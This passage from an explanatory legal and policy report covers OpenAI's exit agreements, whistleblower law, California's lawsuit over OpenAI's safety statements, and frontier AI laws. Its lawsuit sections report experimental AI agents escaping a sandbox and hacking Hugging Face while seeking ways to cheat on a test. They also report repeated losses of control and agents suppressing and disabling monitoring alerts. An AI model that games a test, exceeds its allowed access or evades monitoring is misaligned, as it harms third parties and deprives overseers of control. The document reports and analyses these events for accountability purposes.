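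The evidence of a breach is strongest on staffing. The nonprofit's directors work part-time, and Not For Private Gain urged the public in November 2025 to watch whether OpenAI gave them help. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part that "ensures safety". His testimony is hard to reconcile with an agreement that puts the nonprofit's committee in charge of halting unsafe releases. However, the agreement obliges OpenAI to provide only what the nonprofit "reasonably requires", and OpenAI may have provided help it has not announced.

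The Hugging Face incident is weaker evidence, at least for the rule about the mission. A serious failure of safeguards does not show that directors put profits first, and the public does not know what the directors were told. Not For Private Gain acknowledges that the committee's role is unclear.

OpenAI Report Card, a harsher review by critics in October 2026, complained that nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sat on both boards. It also pointed to a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares. By its count, OpenAI had dissolved four safety teams in about two years, starting with Superalignment. It accused OpenAI of dropping safety from its mission statement during the reorganization. Not For Private Gain found no change to the mission since the reorganization, so both claims can be true.

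OpenAI does not appear to have replied to either review. California Attorney General Bonta later sued the company over its safety statements. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not the memorandum.

### The exit agreements

Outsiders learned about the missing compute only because insiders talked, and OpenAI had given them strong reasons not to. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, revealed that departing staff had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. The agreement also barred them from acknowledging that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and broke the promise, could lose vested equity, meaning shares or similar rights they had already earned. For many employees this equity was worth far more than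 their salary, and some of Kahn's sources said they stayed anonymous because they feared losing their equity.

In a response on X on May 18, 2024, Altman wrote that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and was already correcting its paperwork, and that worried former employees could contact him.

Four days later Vox published company documents that made his account harder to believe. In April 2023 Altman had signed the founding papers of the entity that held employees' equity. These papers gave OpenAI broad powers to take equity back or stop people from selling it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a letter telling a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days or lose vested equity. Kwon apologized and said that OpenAI's team had noticed the problem about a month earlier and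 that he was responsible for how long it had gone on.

Altman's signature shows that he could have known a year before he denied knowing, and senior colleagues knew before the press did. The signature does not prove that he knew, because chief executives sign long documents prepared by their lawyers and may not read every clause. His denial is very hard to disprove because it was about his own state of mind.

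Later that month OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not canceled any vested equity and would not. It also released most of them from their promise not to criticize the company, except those to whom it had made the same promise. Unlike the 20% pledge, the equity promise was made in writing to specific people about their own property, so any of them could sue if OpenAI broke it.

### Whistleblower protection

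In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements with its staff. They alleged that the agreements required employees to give up the SEC's financial rewards for whistleblowers and to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms.

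The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, which forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency. A company can break the rule by having staff sign a restrictive contract, even one it never enforces, so Altman's point that OpenAI had never taken anyone's equity would not be a complete defense. The rule also covers private companies. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 to settle SEC charges that its exit agreements made employees waive whistleblower awards. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action against OpenAI.

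Federal law protects employees of any company from retaliation if they report securities violations to the SEC, but under *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) they must report to the SEC before the employer retaliates. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects people who report fraud internally, but mainly at listed companies. It has covered Anthropic's staff since the company's listing and would cover OpenAI's after an IPO. Neither law does much to protect employees who report a safety risk that involves no fraud on investors.

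California's frontier AI law, SB 53, partly filled that gap in January 2026. It protects employees of frontier developers who manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Developers may not punish these employees for reporting certain dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with power to act, or use contracts to prevent such reports. The employee must reasonably believe that the company is breaking the law or that its activities create a specific and substantial danger linked to a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns and update them monthly on their reports.

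A Superalignment researcher denied compute today would probably be the kind of employee SB 53 protects. But a shortage of chips for long-term research might not count as a specific and substantial danger, and the law does not protect employees who take their concerns to a journalist, as Kahn's sources did.

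## California's lawsuit over OpenAI's safety statements

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its statements about its current safety practices. He alleges that the company misled the public by saying it closely monitored experimental AI systems in secure environments. Unlike the investors suing Oracle and CoreWeave, he doesn't have to find anyone who lost money on a security. SB 53, a newer California law, prohibits false statements about catastrophic AI risk, but Bonta did not cite it on the first page of his complaint.

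### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity abilities of experimental models in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep them off the open internet. AI agents running on those models escaped the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI said the models were looking for information that would help them cheat on the test, and found it, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026).

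OpenAI announced an "unprecedented cyber incident" on July 21, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The damage to Hugging Face seems to have been limited. The company, which Nvidia bought in September for about $13 billion, found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected any other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data, presumably meaning its own customers' data.

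### What OpenAI said and what the state alleges

The California Attorney General accuses OpenAI of misleading people about its monitoring, its test environments and its safeguards during development.

| What OpenAI told the public, according to the state | What the state alleges |
|---|---|
| It monitored its models robustly and kept constant oversight of experimental tests | For weeks, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources. By its own account, it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later |
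| Its test environments were secure enough to stop models from doing damage outside | Agents attacked Hugging Face and other targets, including foreign government databases with health information. OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing |
| It applied appropriate safeguards throughout development | OpenAI broke its own internal policies, left out of experimental models the protections it gives public ones, and kept testing despite evidence that its defenses were too weak |

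Whether OpenAI's safety statements were false depends largely on their exact wording. "We monitor our models" can be true even if the monitoring fails. But a claim that people watched every test would be false if one test went unwatched, and a claim that agents could not reach the internet would be false if one agent did.

The allegation about test environments has the best evidence, because OpenAI has confirmed much of it. Xinhua reports that on August 26 OpenAI acknowledged that its models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and had compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure. OpenAI may still have believed its sandboxes were secure when it said so, but that defense would be much weaker for statements made after warning signs began to appear.

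Testing a model without safeguards is weaker evidence of deception, because evaluators often remove a model's usual restrictions to find out how much harm it could do. But such tests make a secure sandbox more important, so the allegation matters most in combination with the escapes.

Boone reports that Bonta also relies on OpenAI's later publications. In early October OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. About a month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. These findings cast doubt on OpenAI's monitoring, but they don't show what the company knew when it gave its earlier assurances.

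OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents, according to Xinhua. This misled the public if OpenAI presented the 27 as a complete list, but not if it presented them as examples. The incidents may vary widely in seriousness. Bonta described them as "involving loss of control and access to third-party networks and websites" and complained that OpenAI had not given him the details he needed to evaluate them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether most of them resembled the attack on Hugging Face or ended harmlessly within minutes.

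### Unfair competition

Bonta's first legal claim is that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice is "unlawful" if it violates some other law. Courts have several tests for "unfair"; one is to weigh the harm a practice does against its usefulness. "Fraudulent" is broader here than in securities law and covers any practice likely to deceive the public. Bonta does not need to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that anyone believed it. Private plaintiffs must show that they lost money, but the attorney general, who sues on behalf of the public, does not have to show that anyone did.

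OpenAI could argue that it was contributing to a public debate about AI safety, not advertising a product. The California Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). Nike had defended working conditions at its suppliers' factories in press releases and letters to newspapers and universities. The court held that these statements could count as commercial speech, which has less constitutional protection, because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to an audience that included customers. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to review the decision, then dismissed the case without ruling, and the parties settled.

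When an AI company describes how it tests its models, it is also making factual claims about its own operations, and many of its readers are customers. *Kasky* therefore supports Bonta's case, at least where OpenAI made specific claims, such as those about how a sandbox works, rather than puffery.

### Public nuisance

Bonta's second claim is public nuisance, an old doctrine that governments have used against blocked roads and polluted rivers. In California a nuisance can be anything that harms health or interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. It is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. The state must show that the interference is substantial and unreasonable, but it does not have to show that OpenAI told the public anything false.

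He argues that OpenAI's tests endanger anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) says the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's unsafe experiments.

The state's best precedent is probably *People v. ConAgra* (2017), in which a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. The companies later settled for $305 million. Lead paint was still on the walls of many houses when that case reached court, whereas OpenAI can argue that the attack on Hugging Face is over and that it has since strengthened its safeguards. Bonta therefore has to show a continuing danger, and the other escapes matter as evidence of one.

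Some courts have resisted extending nuisance law. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, ruling that the state's nuisance law did not cover the marketing of a legal product. California courts don't have to follow that decision, and Bonta is challenging OpenAI's own conduct rather than what customers did with a product. Still, no court appears to have decided whether unsafe AI testing can be a public nuisance.

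### What the state is asking for

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. He also wants OpenAI to repay money it obtained improperly, give up profits from the violations, and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and its for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC.

The size of the penalties depends on how the judge counts violations. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the two defendants would together owe at most $400,000. If a million California customers had each received a misleading assurance, and each assurance counted separately, the maximum would be $5 billion. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a case about the marketing of pelvic mesh implants, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million. The trial judge had counted misleading communications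 one by one and imposed $1,250 for each.

The court orders may matter more to the public than the money. A judge could require OpenAI to isolate its most capable models more strictly or to let outsiders inspect its test environments. But the judge would have to define those duties precisely enough to enforce them, and a sandbox that is secure this year may be inadequate for next year's models.

### OpenAI's response and the state of the case

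OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. OpenAI also said it had published a detailed technical report and a separate independent report, notified affected organizations, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing such incidents (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

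OpenAI is right that other companies have had similar problems. Meta said in August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test by an outside contractor, and Anthropic had also described models getting around other companies' security, according to an Associated Press story carried by SHOOTonline. But this does not rebut the allegation that OpenAI gave false assurances. Whether it is fair to sue only OpenAI depends partly on what its competitors told the public about their own tests. Bonta said in September that his team was "looking very closely" at Anthropic as well (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*), but he does not appear to have sued it.

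Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, Johnson (2026) quotes his complaint that OpenAI had answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with his office. Bonta sued 47 days after serving a subpoena on September 30, and companies often take longer to hand over large numbers of internal documents. But OpenAI evidently had some record of the 80 incidents, so a lack of time may not fully explain why it withheld the details.

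On November 22 Bonta wrote in his newsletter that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The case has just begun. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, and the court appears to have issued no ruling by early December.

Other states are also pursuing OpenAI, mostly over harm to users. An investigation by 42 attorneys general, which Stan reported in June, began before the attack on Hugging Face, but New York also subpoenaed records on the company's models and internal policies, which may include relevant documents. At least eight other states had sued by November over ChatGPT's effects on children and vulnerable adults. The Florida Attorney General's Office, which also alleges deceptive practices and a public nuisance,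 wants to hold Altman personally liable, whereas Bonta named no executives.

After the attack, a coalition of attorneys general demanded more transparency from OpenAI. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, imprecisely stated that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model in July, but according to California, the agents had escaped from a research environment.

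### SB 53's ban on false statements

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it has stricter rules for those with annual revenue above $500 million, which it calls "large" developers. Large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk.

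SB 53 bars frontier developers from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models" or about how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it.

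A statement has to meet both parts of the exception, so a company could still be liable for an executive's sincere but careless statement. That makes SB 53 stricter than Rule 10b-5, which requires intent or recklessness, but more forgiving than Section 11, under which good faith does not protect the company. SB 53 also covers statements made outside official documents. If a chief executive speaking for the company misdescribed its safety tests on a podcast, the state could argue that the company had broken the law, whether or not anyone bought shares.

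### Why the complaint's caption omits SB 53

The caption of Bonta's complaint cites only the laws behind his two claims. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under SB 53, developers must report a loss of control as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if it does so in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

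The reporting threshold doesn't fully explain the omission, because SB 53's ban on false statements has no injury requirement. But Bonta would have to show that OpenAI's assurances concerned catastrophic risk, which the law defines as mass casualties or enormous damage from a single incident. He could plausibly argue this because the definition includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision. OpenAI could reply that it was describing ordinary security, or that its statements were reasonable and made in good faith. SB 53 also doesn't apply to statements OpenAI made before 2026.

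The Unfair Competition Law avoids these arguments and lets Bonta seek court orders and restitution as well as penalties. Because any violation of another law can count as an unlawful business practice, he may also be able to argue that OpenAI broke SB 53 without suing for SB 53's own penalties. The caption therefore doesn't rule out a claim based on SB 53. His allegation that OpenAI broke its own internal policies would fit such a claim if those policies were part of its published framework.

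### The Midas Project's allegation

About six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking it. The allegation, which *Fortune* reported in February 2026, concerned OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first of its models that the company had rated a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that, under OpenAI's framework, this rating required extra safeguards against the model acting against its developers' intentions, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

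OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also act autonomously over long periods, and that it had no evidence this model could do so. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it complied with SB 53. Bonta's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no enforcement action appears to have followed.

This dispute exposed a weakness in laws that hold companies to rules they write themselves. If a company's framework is ambiguous, the company can adopt the more convenient reading when a release is due. The good-faith exception might protect OpenAI's statements about its compliance, but it applies only to statements. If a court accepted the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI's sincere belief in its own reading would not excuse a failure to follow the framework. The attack on Hugging Face five months later involved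 experimental models, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI had misjudged GPT-5.3-Codex.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 resemble California's law. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, uses fines for misinformation to protect regulators rather than the public. The New York dates and reporting deadline come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the Illinois audit rule comes from the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

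| Law | In force | What large developers must disclose | How it deals with false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | A public safety framework, and critical safety incidents within 15 days | Bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | A public safety framework, and critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Largely follows California's approach, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
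| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | A public safety framework and incident reports | Annual independent audits from 2028, which could reveal a false statement |
| European Union, AI Act | Fines for general-purpose models since August 2026 | Technical documents for regulators, and serious incidents involving the most capable models | Fines for giving the European Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information on request: up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

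The European maximum is much larger for a big company. Three percent of the roughly $36 billion in revenue OpenAI expected for 2026 would be about $1.1 billion, more than a thousand times California's maximum for one violation. The European Commission used similar powers in 2017, when it fined Facebook €110 million for giving misleading information during a review of its purchase of WhatsApp. But the AI Act's fine for misinformation would not apply if an executive exaggerated a model's safety in an interview or blog post, as long as the company answered the Commission's questions accurately.

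### Whether penalties make companies say less

A company's lawyers may conclude from Bonta's suit that it should publish less about safety, because much of his evidence came from OpenAI itself. That evidence includes OpenAI's August report, its October disclosure about monitoring and its admission of more than 80 losses of control. He also cites the company's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade, as evidence that the attack was foreseeable.

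Nike's behavior after *Kasky* supports this worry. After losing in the California Supreme Court, Nike withheld its next corporate responsibility report from the public and did not publish another until 2005, after the case had settled.

Defenders of the frontier AI laws reply that companies can no longer legally stay silent. Nike published its reports voluntarily, but SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and to release a safety report with each new frontier model. The penalty for failing to publish can be as high as the penalty for publishing something false. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith should also reassure honest, careful companies.

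This reply is convincing for the documents the law requires, but it doesn't cover much of what made OpenAI's disclosures useful. By the state's own reading, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, and it may not have required reports of most of the other incidents either. A cautious lawyer would cut such voluntary disclosures first. Companies also write their own frameworks, so they can replace a specific commitment with a vague one that is easier to keep. The maximum penalty of $1 million is also a weak deterrent, since OpenAI takes in that much about every 15 minutes at its expected 2026 revenue.

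Lawmakers could require companies to report more. A rule covering every serious escape from a test environment, whether or not anyone was injured, would have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack to the state. In August, OpenAI said SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*), though it had originally opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The legislature had already weakened SB 53 once after lobbying by the technology industry (Winshell, 2025, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*).

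The Constitution limits how much a state can make companies say. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they handled content such as hate speech and misinformation. The court considered these reports more than routine commercial disclosures because companies had to take positions on controversial subjects. A requirement to report the number of escaped AI agents would probably be easier to defend, since a count is closer to a plain fact, but a company could still object to giving its opinion of how likely a catastrophe is.

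Audits and reports to regulators would avoid some of these problems. An auditor who can read incident logs does not depend on what a company chooses to publish, so a vague framework would hide less. Illinois will test this approach when its audits begin in 2028, but the public will benefit only if the auditors are independent in practice and companies can't conceal the auditors' main findings.
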